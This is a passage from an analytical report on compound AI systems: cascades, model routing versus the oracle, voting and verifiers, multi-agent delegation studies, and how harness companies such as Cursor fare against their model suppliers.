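1 + 0.30 × 10 = 4 cents

Always calling the expensive model would cost 10 cents per request. A router that perfectly predicted which requests the cheap model could handle would average 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 10 = 3.7 cents, because it would call the cheap model only for those requests. The cascade saves money as long as the share of requests the cheap model handles is larger than the ratio of the two prices, here 10%. These figures exclude the cost of checking the cheap model's answers. If each check is a 1-cent model call, the cascade's average cost rises from 4 to 5 cents.

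An answer that passes the check may still be wrong. Suppose the expensive model would get 95% of the accepted requests right, and 80% of the harder ones that the check passes on, or 90.5% overall. If a share w of the accepted answers is wrong, the cascade's quality is

0.70 × (1 − w) + 0.30 × 0.80

| Accepted answers that are wrong | Cascade's quality | Compared with the expensive model alone | Average cost |
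|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | +3.5 points | 4 cents |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0 | 4 cents |
| 10% | 87.0% | −3.5 points | 4 cents |
| 20% | 80.0% | −10.5 points | 4 cents |

With a perfect check, the cascade is more accurate than the expensive model, because it keeps the cheaper model's right answers to some questions that the expensive model would have missed. As the check gets worse, accuracy falls but the cost doesn't change, so an operator who watches only the bill won't notice. When 10% of accepted answers are wrong, the cascade saves $1.71 for each right answer it loses. At 20%, it saves only 57 cents, which is too little to justify the loss in most professional work.

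Li and colleagues tested a cascade in the style of FrugalGPT that tried Qwen3-235B first and then GPT-5. It was hard for the cascade to save money without falling below GPT-5's accuracy. The weak part was the check that decided whether to accept Qwen's answers. At the two models' prices, the check needed to accept only slightly more than 5% of those answers for the cascade to save money, and a cascade scores below its expensive model only when the answers it accepts are worse than the ones the expensive model would have given to the same requests.

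### The oracle and the models' shared failures

Researchers measure how much routing could achieve by comparing routers with an *oracle*, a hypothetical router that always picks a model that answers correctly if the pool contains one. They calculate the oracle's score after running every model on every question. The usual baseline is the *best single model*, the one with the highest average score. The oracle beats this baseline by the share of questions that the best single model gets wrong and at least one other model gets right.

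That lead depends on the models failing on different questions. If two models are each right 80% of the time and fail on the same questions, the oracle also scores 80% and routing cannot raise the score. The oracle scores 96% if their failures are independent, and 100% if they never fail together. A strong model may therefore add little to a pool if it resembles one already there. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's score rose quickly as a small pool grew to a moderate size, and barely rose after that.

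Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FlexRouter*, built a router that selects up to ten models per request, favouring models with different weaknesses. With a pool of 5,000 models, at least one selected model answered correctly on 99.1% of questions, averaged over six benchmarks, compared with 85.5% for a reference model such as GPT-4. Wei and colleagues caution that users would not get this accuracy, because a verifier, a vote or a person must still pick out the right answer.

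Luck also inflates such figures. Ten independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. An oracle over many models counts every lucky guess as a success, although no router could have predicted it. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) makes this argument about any oracle built from one sampled answer per model. In its test of a pool with current reasoning models, choosing the right model for each question would have gained an estimated 1.27 points over the best single model.

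*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) compared five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices during training. It measured the share of problems on which a model's chance of success reached 10%. The oracle appeared to lead by 11.3 points, but noise alone reproduced 9.6 of them. Five versions of one model are unlikely to specialise much, so noise probably explains less of the lead in a pool of different models.

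### How close routers get

Li and colleagues also tested routers on 20 small models of about seven billion parameters each, using 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the average scores:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8 |
| RouterDC | 61.3 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| GraphRouter | 70.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9 |
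| Avengers | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6 |

The four best routers score within two points of one another, although MODEL-SAT trains about 14 billion parameters and Avengers trains no neural network. The best of them gains about four points over the best single model, while the oracle gains almost 24. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found the same pattern across 21 routing methods and five benchmarks. The top five methods did not differ significantly in accuracy, and even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

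Li and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to questions that only a few models answer correctly. When at most three of the 20 models were right, Avengers picked one of them 24.6% of the time. They see this as room for better routers, but some of the gap probably comes from lucky guesses. On a question with ten options, 20 models guessing at random would produce two right answers on average, and these would look the same as right answers from the few models that could actually solve the question.

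The routers mostly seem to learn what kind of task a request belongs to. In the table, choosing one model per dataset does slightly better than any router. With the 13 leading models, the best router improved on GPT-5's average score by up to 4%, while choosing the best model for each dataset would have improved it by about 4.9%, calculated from the published scores. The best router could also match GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost, only slightly better than the 26% saved by sending three datasets to Qwen. Both per-dataset choices have an unfair advantage because they were made in hindsight, using the same results they are judged on.

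More than half of that 4.9% comes from software repair, where GPT-5 scored 15.8% and the best models scored 34.6%. The leaderboard results described earlier showed that GPT-5's repair score depends heavily on the harness, so part of the apparent gain from routing may come from avoiding a bad match between model and harness.

Some routers did worse than using a single model for every request. OpenRouter's commercial auto-router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose. It chose from a larger pool than the other routers did, so its score is not exactly comparable with theirs.

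### A fixed table instead of a learned router

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, directly tested how much task type matters. Fourteen current models answered 294 questions covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran each question twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Claude Opus 5, the best single model, got 245 questions right at $7.69 per run, and the oracle got 274.

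Sending each task type to its best model closes 21 questions of the 29-question gap between them, and choosing by language as well closes two more. Lee then made a table that assigns a model to each of the 21 combinations of task type and language, preferring the cheaper model when an accuracy lead did not hold in both runs. Routing with this table got 262 questions right for $3.33.

These results probably overstate how well the table would perform. Lee chose its entries using the same 294 questions that produced its score, with only 14 questions for each entry, so a model could win a place by luck. The chosen model was the sole top scorer for only five of the 21 entries. Repeating the experiment with identical settings changed 5.37% of the individual scores, and the table's lead over Claude Opus 5 is 5.78% of the questions. Each task type also came from a single source, so the table may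 partly reflect the quirks of particular datasets. Real requests don't come with labels, so a deployed table would need a classifier, though telling Korean from Hindi or code from arithmetic is easy.

Part of the cost saving comes from choosing a cheaper single model. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 244 questions right, one fewer than Claude Opus 5, at 15% of the list price per token. The models may use different numbers of tokens, but an operator could probably save a good deal by switching to Gemini 3.7 Flash without a router.

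Claude Fable 5, which handles coding questions in Korean, accounts for $2.92 of the table's $3.33 cost. When Lee sent all coding questions to Grok 4.3 instead, the total cost fell to $0.51 and the score to 259. That three-question difference is well within the variation between runs, so the cheaper table is better for most purposes.

A table also needs maintenance. Lee calculates that price changes could alter up to 16 of the 21 entries, and adding a model to the pool means rechecking every entry.

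### A more favourable result for learned routers

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMRouter* that learned routers improved on the strongest fixed-model baseline by 14.6%. The study used 18 open-weight models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. The 14.6% gain matches the results on general tasks such as knowledge questions, mathematics and code, where the learned router RouterDC scored 80.6 and the largest model scored 70.3.

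The largest model is a weak baseline. It averaged 38.7 over all seven test columns, which also include long conversations, images, video and time series, while the smallest model averaged 37.9. Feng and colleagues did not compare the routers with whichever of the 18 models had the best average. The closest comparison they report is with EloRouter, which ranks models by their past record and ignores the content of the request. EloRouter averaged 44.7 and the best learned router averaged 45.5, so most of the improvement over the largest model came from choosing a better model overall.

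The exception was general tasks, where EloRouter scored only 64.2, 16 points below RouterDC, so reading the request seems to have helped a great deal. But the advantage didn't carry over to other kinds of request. RouterDC's average over all seven columns was 36.3, below the largest model's, and in LLMRouterBench it scored almost seven points below the best single model.

### Different models for different steps

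There are more routing decisions to make in a pipeline, since one model may be good at finding information and another at using it. Feng and colleagues used routers to choose a model for each agent in five kinds of multi-agent system. The best router averaged 76.5, compared with 71.5 when the largest model was used throughout. EloRouter, which ignores the content of each step, scored 75.3, so here too most of the gain was possible without using that content.

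*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) studies pipelines in which each step uses the same model for every request. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten models and six steps give a million combinations. The paper's method, LLMSelector, takes one step at a time, uses a language model to judge how well each candidate performs that step, and assigns the best one. It stops when no single change helps or the budget runs out.

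They report gains of 5% to 70% over using the best single model at every step, measured on questions held back from the search. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and others available in early 2025. The two largest gains, 70 and 56 points, came from artificial tasks the researchers built to study a two-step pipeline. On the four existing benchmarks, the scores imply gains of 5 to 9 points, although the paper reports one of these gains as 11 points.

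The 70-point gain came from combining two models with different weaknesses. The first step was to find one question in a table of 200 entries, and the second was to answer it. Every question included a comparison of 10.9 with 10.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right question every time but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11, so it scored 0% when it handled both steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the numbers correctly but often picked the wrong question, and scored 30%. The pipeline scored 100% with Claude on the first step and Gemini on the second. A single model without either weakness would also score 100%, so mixing models would no longer improve the score once such a model was available.

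This example also shows why judging each step separately can matter. A simpler search that looked only at final scores got stuck on using GPT-4o mini for both steps, because changing either model alone brought no improvement. The language model that judged each step correctly rated Claude as better at the first one, even though the final answer was still wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference between the 14.6% in LLMRouter and the 4% in LLMRouterBench comes from their baselines. LLMRouter compares routing with the largest model in the pool, and LLMRouterBench compares it with the best, which is harder to beat. The gain from routing also depends on the mix of requests. A company that handles code, translation and customer questions can gain from sending each to a different model, but one that handles only insurance claims has much less to gain unless its models differ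 in how well they handle particular kinds of claim.

A simple rule also recovered more of the oracle's lead in Lee's study than in LLMRouterBench. Choosing a model by task type closed 72% of the lead in Lee's study, while choosing by dataset closed 22% for the 20 small models in LLMRouterBench. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference. Many of the small models' datasets have a short list of possible answers, while most of Lee's tasks require a number, a working program or a correctly filled form, which a model can rarely guess. If luck inflates the oracle's lead, any rule will appear to recover less of it. The other likely cause is that Lee fitted the table to the same questions used to score it.

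Running each model several times on the same questions would help to settle this, because no router could rely on a success that disappears when the model answers again. Choosing a table on one set of questions and scoring it on another would show how much routing by task type really helps. When Cakiroglu and colleagues built a control in which the models specialised in predictable ways, a router recovered about half of the oracle's lead, so routers can find real differences between models when those differences can be predicted from the request.

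## Voting, checking and delegation: when more calls help

Besides routing requests to different models, an operator can make several calls for each request. The system can run the same question many times and return the most common answer, generate several candidates and use a verifier to choose among them, or split the task among agents. The extra calls always cost money, and in all three designs they can raise or lower accuracy.

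### Voting

A voting system samples several answers from a model, with some randomness so that they differ, and returns the most common one. Google's reported score for Gemini Ultra on MMLU came from a vote over 32 calls per question. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) measured how GPT-3.5's accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions changed with the number of calls. Extra calls could first raise accuracy and then lower it, as happened on 500 fact-checking questions when the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000.

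Voting over many calls makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. On one fact-checking question, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 67% of the time, so a vote over many calls nearly always got it right. On another, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so the vote nearly always got it wrong. As the number of calls increases, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one.

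Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers. On half the questions, the model answers correctly 70% of the time, and on the other half it answers correctly 40% of the time.

| Calls per question | Easier half | Harder half | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 56.8% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 58.4% |
| 101 | about 100% | about 2% | about 51% |
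| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy rises at first because the easier questions gain faster than the harder ones lose. Let α be the share of easier questions, p₁ and p₂ the chances of a right answer on the easier and harder ones, and K an odd number of calls. With M = (K + 1)/2, going from K calls to K + 2 changes overall accuracy in proportion to

α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]^M − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]^M

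Going from one call to three raises accuracy, because the gain on the easier questions is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.042 and the loss on the harder ones is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.024. Each further pair of calls multiplies the gain by 0.21 and the loss by 0.24, so the loss shrinks more slowly and exceeds the gain after eleven calls. This happens because two more votes can change the result only when the vote is nearly tied, and as calls are added, near-ties become rare most slowly on questions where the model's accuracy is closest to 50%.

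Chen and colleagues' formula gives 10.4 as the best number of calls in this example, and the nearest odd number is eleven. The conditions in their theorem on when accuracy rises and then falls are reversed for this case, but their simulations agree with the table.

At best, voting adds only 3.4 points here, for eleven times the cost of one call. An operator can estimate the best number of calls from a small sample of questions with known answers, as Chen and colleagues did by fitting a curve to results from a few vote sizes. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would answer many of the same questions correctly almost every time, but the limit still applies to the questions the newer model usually gets wrong. Voting also needs answers that a program can match and count, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than essays.

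### Why repeated calls share errors

If each call in the example had an independent 55% chance of being right, voting would be right 63% of the time with eleven calls and about 84% with 101. The actual figures are 58.4% and 51%, because calls about the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The correlation between two calls is only about 0.09, but that is enough to make accuracy approach 50% instead of 100% as calls are added.

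All the calls use the same trained parameters. If the training text often repeated a misconception, or training rewarded a shortcut that fails on this question, every sample is biased towards the same mistake. Adding randomness makes the samples more varied but doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

Different models can also share a bias. Developers train them on much of the same public text and sometimes on one another's outputs, and tune them for similar tests. This probably helps explain why models that missed a question about Colombian law usually chose the same wrong option. An ambiguous question or a faulty answer key would also make many models appear to fail together.

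### Checking

With a verifier, the right answer no longer has to be the most common one. It only has to appear once, provided that the verifier recognises it. If each draft is right with probability p, a perfect verifier finds a right answer among K drafts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

In the example above, three calls and a perfect verifier would get about 88% of the questions right, compared with 56.8% for a three-way vote. With the same verifier, eleven calls would get 99.8%. Generating many candidates therefore suits programming, where software can run each one to check it. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million programs per problem, filtered them and matched the 85th percentile of human competitors.

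An imperfect verifier may or may not escape the limit on voting. Chen and colleagues studied a system in which a model reads each draft's answer and explanation, discards the drafts it considers wrong, and takes a vote among the rest. With enough calls, this system settles on the answer that is most common among the accepted drafts. If the verifier accepts a right draft with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, and there are two possible answers, the right answer wins when

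p × s > (1 − p) × f

On the harder questions, where p is 40%, a verifier that accepts 90% of right drafts must accept fewer than 60% of wrong ones. The table shows results above and below that threshold. It also includes a system that returns the first draft the verifier accepts, like a coding agent that stops once the tests pass.

| Wrong drafts accepted | Accepted drafts that are right, harder half | Overall accuracy, first accepted draft | Overall accuracy, vote among very many accepted drafts |
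|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 67% | 77% | 100% |
| 70% | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 55% | 50% |

A large vote can still correct for the mistakes of a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong drafts. If the verifier accepts 70% of them, the wrong answer is still the most common one on the harder questions, and a large vote does worse than taking the first accepted draft. At 90%, the verifier accepts right and wrong drafts equally often, so using it doesn't improve accuracy.

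These figures assume that the verifier is equally good on every question, but a verifier that resembles the generator tends to miss the generator's usual mistakes. Even when GPT-3.5 filtered its own answers, accuracy on the fact-checking questions still rose and then fell as the number of calls grew, and accuracy on high-school physics fell and then rose.

A check is more likely to catch a model's errors if it brings in information from outside the model. The result of running a program or looking up a figure in a database does not depend on the model's own assessment of its answer. These checks can still miss errors, as when wrong patches passed SWE-bench's tests, but more thorough tests can catch some of them.

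### What combining copies can add

Voting and checking select from answers that a single call could have produced. A system can also merge several outputs into a new one, for example by joining two lists of references. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* examines when merging produces an output that no single call to the same model could.

The paper describes an output as a vector x whose entries measure its characteristics, such as the number of references on each topic. A call returns the x that maximises

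R(F(x)), subject to Cx ≤ 0, x ≥ 0 and a total size of at most E

The constraints C represent what the model cannot do, and E is the computing budget. F contains the features that a prompt can ask for, which may be coarser than what the designer wants, and R is the weight the prompt gives them. Combining outputs adds something new if single calls can produce each part but no choice of R and E would make one call produce the whole.

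The main theorem gives a necessary condition. A way of combining outputs can add something new only if it does at least one of the following:

- **Feasibility expansion:** the result lies outside the model's constraints. Suppose a model always invents at least one reference for every ten real ones. Keeping only the references that appear in two separate lists could bring the rate below that, as long as the two copies invent different references.
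- **Support expansion:** the result has more kinds of content than the parts. Suppose a designer wants five papers purely on economics and five purely on computer science, but can ask only for "more economics" and "more computer science". If a paper on both subjects counts 0.8 towards each, ten of those score 8 and 8, while the list the designer wants scores 5 and 5. Any prompt that rewards the two subjects will therefore favour the mixed papers. Asking two copies for one subject each and joining their lists solves the problem.
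- **Binding set contraction:** each part sits at a limit of what the model can do, and the result sits inside that limit.

A method that does none of these adds nothing new, however poor the designer's prompts are. Doing one of them does not guarantee a benefit, but the paper also proves stronger versions of the three conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Majority voting can't add anything new in this sense, because it returns an output that a single call already gave, but it makes a good output more likely.

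The theory applies most clearly to limits that come from the model. Limits that come from the prompt are less permanent, since a designer who can write "five of each, and nothing on both" no longer needs two copies of the model if it follows the instruction. The paper demonstrates all three mechanisms with GPT-5.4 and two older models, but only on a toy task of generating references. It also does not address whether the new output is worth the cost of several calls.

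### Splitting the work among agents

With delegation, several agents could in principle find more between them than a single agent would, but they have to spend some of their budget on messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. Its current version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five architectures and six benchmarks. It includes 260 of the 270 possible combinations because one model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks.

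Kim and colleagues compared five designs, giving each the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget. The first is a single agent. In the *independent* design, several agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the *centralised* design, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In the *decentralised* design, the agents debate one another. The *hybrid* design has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message each other directly.

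| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
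| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a gain of 28 percentage points. The largest loss was 70.0% on PlanCraft, where the independent design scored 17.0%. Multi-agent systems did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all benchmarks and designs. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little, because each configuration ran only 20 tasks on those benchmarks.

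How easily each task can be divided among agents explains the two extremes well. To analyse a merger, one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third studies the effect on operations. But in PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

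The independent design had the lowest average, 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for the single agent. Its final step didn't vote or check anything, so this was a weak use of parallel agents. Kim and colleagues report that this design amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for the centralised one. Those figures are estimates, based on the text of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

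Building a team from different models did not reliably help either. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams of mixed models scored an average of 12.6 points below teams of the stronger model alone, so any benefit from more varied errors was evidently too small to make up for the weaker model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, a gain that Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger model.

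Adding more agents can also eventually reduce accuracy. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) put one to eight copies of the same model into a discussion. As teams grew, those using models with about 70 billion parameters improved and then declined, while those using models with 7 or 8 billion got worse from the start. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight, even when filler text kept the input length constant. Each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the rise is six more correct answers out of 51 and the fall is four fewer. The pattern is plausible, but there is too little data to determine the best team size.

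### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 260 results and estimated that the overhead of coordination outweighs its benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The reasoning is that a team must exchange messages on every task, but it can improve the result only on tasks that one agent would have failed.

In the regression, adding agents helped less where the single agent already did well. The 45% figure is the single-agent score at which this saturation effect cancels the general benefit of adding agents. It is imprecise because that general benefit is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The saturation effect also loses significance once the analysis allows for the results coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, but the term that holds up best after their corrections is the single agent's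 score by itself, which shows only that teams also do better on tasks where a single agent does well.

The regression explains a little over a third of the variation in results, and the benchmark averages fit the rule only loosely. A decentralised team beat the single agent on Workbench even though the single agent scored well above 45%, and a centralised team did 19.2% worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench even though the single agent scored well below 45%. Kim and colleagues report that the rule did better in a check of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, correctly predicting in 15 of them whether the best team would beat the single agent.

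The rule would match some results even if it were false, because a lucky run by the single agent raises its score and shrinks the team's apparent gain. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) simulated a test of that size in which the gain did not depend on the single agent's ability, and the rule was still right about 60% of the time. In the real test, it was right in 15 of 16 cases, which is well above that rate, but it is safer to treat the rule as a reason to test a single agent first than as a threshold.

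### Agents that serve customers

Yang and Shi's main study, from October 2026, tested the rule on customer service, where a person supplies information one message at a time. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations in which a model played an airline, retail or telecom customer. The single agent used the benchmark's standard design. The agent team used the same model in three roles: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database, and an adviser on company policy. Each team could write up to four times as much text as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

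The team did worse in 12 of the 13 model-domain pairings that passed basic checks and tied in the other. The average change across the 12 pairings in the main analysis was −28 points (95% interval −44 to −12). The rule correctly predicted losses in the ten pairings clearly above 45%, but always predicting a loss would have been equally accurate there. In the two pairings clearly below 45%, the rule predicted a gain, but the team lost 13 and 22 points.

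About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team used up its budget. With the limit removed, one of the two weak pairings matched the single agent but used 5.5 times the usual amount of text, and the second still trailed by 10 points. The team also did not clearly prevent the errors it was meant to catch. Wrongful changes to the database fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, a difference that chance could explain.

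The team's orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, which was a serious handicap. Only 25% of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written, while the plan required 90%. Showing it the descriptions raised the figure to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with that fix. The study is therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against better-designed ones. Two pairings are also too few to reject the rule below 45%, and the pairing closest to the threshold showed a 10-point gain for the team when a different model played the customer.

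Yang and Shi also gave one agent the team's routine of planning and reviewing, within a single conversation history and under the same budget limit. On telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent scored 36%, the standard single agent 34% and the team 12%. So the routine did not cause the team's lower score with this model on these tasks. The cause was either that the team divided the work or that its planner, unlike the single agent, could not see the tool descriptions.

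### One agent with many skills

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, January 2026) turned this idea into a general method. A *skill* consists of a short description of a job, which the agent uses to choose the skill, and instructions for doing the job. One agent writes, criticises and refines a program in a single call, whereas a multi-agent system would pass it from a coder to a critic and then to a refiner.

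Li converted three small multi-agent systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini into single agents. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics, rose from 84% to 88% on questions that need several facts, and stayed at 100% on programming. The programming score shows little, because Li checked only whether the code was syntactically valid. On average, the single agents used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long, mainly because they didn't have to send the same history to three or four agents.

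Converting a multi-agent system to a single call works only if the agents all use the same model and see the same history, and their work can be put in order without losing information. A pipeline or a writer and critic can meet these conditions. Debates between opponents, agents with private information and independent samples for a vote can't, because each depends on keeping the agents separate. In a single call, the critic has already seen the reasoning it must criticise, so it may be more likely to repeat the same mistake.

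A single agent also has to pick the right skill. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that accuracy stayed high up to a certain library size and then dropped sharply. Skills with similar descriptions caused many of the errors. Grouping the skills, so that the agent chose a group first and then a skill within it, restored some of the lost accuracy.

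## Which advantages last, and who captures them

Li roughly halved the token use of three small agent teams by rewriting each one as a single agent with several skills. Any competitor who reads the paper can do the same, so the saving gives its first user a short lead at best. A lead lasts only if it is hard to copy, it remains after the next base model is released, and its owner, rather than a supplier, keeps the profit.

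### The three tests

How hard an advantage is to copy depends on what a competitor can see and buy. The Codex harness, whose code is public, takes almost no effort to copy. A competitor can also work out much of a closed harness by using the product. It would have much more trouble obtaining five years of records showing how a hospital's staff corrected an AI system's drafts, because nobody sells them.

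A fair version of the second test compares the company's system with a competitor's simplest system, with both running the new model. As in the ten-step chain, a better model can shrink the harness's contribution even as it raises the company's score.

The third test draws on the economist David Teece's 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, which is about why inventors often earn less from an invention than their imitators or suppliers do. Inventors can usually profit from an invention that patents or secrecy protect well. Otherwise, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the *complementary assets*, the other things a product needs to sell, such as factories, a sales force and a repair service. EMI, a British music and electronics company, invented the CT scanner but had no network for selling and servicing medical equipment in the United States. General Electric had one,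 and EMI left the business within about eight years of entering the American market.

Teece also distinguished *generic* assets, which an inventor can hire on the open market, from *specialised* ones, which are tied to the invention. For a company that sells a harness, the base model is a complementary asset, and it is close to generic if several models work about equally well. If only one model works well enough, its developer can raise the price.

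Suppose a coding tool charges a customer $20 a month and spends $12 of that on model calls. If an equally good model is available elsewhere for $12, the supplier can't charge more, and the tool keeps $8. Now suppose the alternative also costs $12 but is worse, and switching to it would lose the tool $5 per customer in sales. The tool would earn only $3 after switching, so its current supplier can charge almost $17 before switching becomes more profitable. The tool's profit then falls from $8 to about $3, even though its software hasn't changed.

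### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor, an AI code editor launched in March 2023, had a popular harness but at first no base model of its own. In Bao's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, an unnamed employee puts Cursor's early share of Anthropic's revenue at about 40% to 50%. Anthropic's executives privately told Cursor that Claude Code was mostly a research project, and Anthropic then released it. By February 2026, Claude Code's sales were running at $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

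OpenAI also competed with Cursor, through Codex. The analyst firm IDC (2026) argues that being both supplier and competitor gave both companies influence over Cursor's costs and over how quickly its models improved. Each extra request meant another payment to a supplier, so revenue could grow faster than margins. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by the investor research firm Sacra, puts Cursor's gross margin at about −20%, an unaudited estimate. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, so at that rate Cursor spent $1.20 to serve customers for every dollar they paid. If the estimate is roughly right, Cursor failed the third test while its sales were growing about fourfold in a year.

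In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting and announced that the company had to develop its own models. The resulting model, Composer, started from Kimi, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A supplier can't withdraw weights that a customer has already downloaded, but using a Chinese model carried a political risk. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, relaying a CNBC report, reports that Cursor told two US House committees it would explore phasing out such models.

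SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 for $60 billion in shares. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites a clause that let it cancel for a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract provided, and refused to supply future models in the meantime. Its stated reason was that Musk's companies had broken earlier agreements and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

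Truell replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%. But according to the job site Simplify's summary of a Wired report, Cursor was one of OpenAI's top five customers by revenue at the start of 2026, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion a year from it. The two figures measure different things at different times, so both could be right. Truell also had good reason to play down the loss while he was negotiating.

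The cutoff never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters story, so outsiders cannot tell which side conceded on price.

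OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. TechCrunch speculated, according to Clubic, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing capacity. Anthropic, which supplies models to SpaceX's editor, Cursor, and also competes with it, already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to the company filing cited in The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026). A supplier is less likely to cut off a customer it depends on for something else.

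Developers could also have worked around the cutoff by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to the editor and paying OpenAI directly. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, points out that this would not have restored several convenient features that depend on model access through Cursor itself. The refusal to supply new models may have hurt Cursor more than the threatened shutoff. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, so Cursor apparently went about three months without direct access to it while Codex, a competing product, had no such restriction.

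Similar cases preceded Cursor's. *Access Revoked*, an AI Central newsletter article, recounts that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access. A competitor's ownership or conduct triggered each decision. A harness company that is only a paying customer may face little risk of a cutoff until a competitor of its supplier wants to buy it, which is also when its owners have the most to gain.

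An inventor without complementary assets can still profit by selling to someone who has them. Cursor's owners sold the company to SpaceX for about 15 times its annualised revenue, by Sacra's calculation, even though its margins were apparently negative. SpaceX owned the computing capacity and the base model that Cursor lacked, and it wanted Cursor's customers and data.

### Seven possible sources of advantage

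The table applies the three tests to each source. Its entries are judgements, because few of these advantages have been measured separately.

| Source | Costly to copy? | Survives the next base model? | Who is likely to keep the profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness design | Usually not | In part | The owner, if several models will do |
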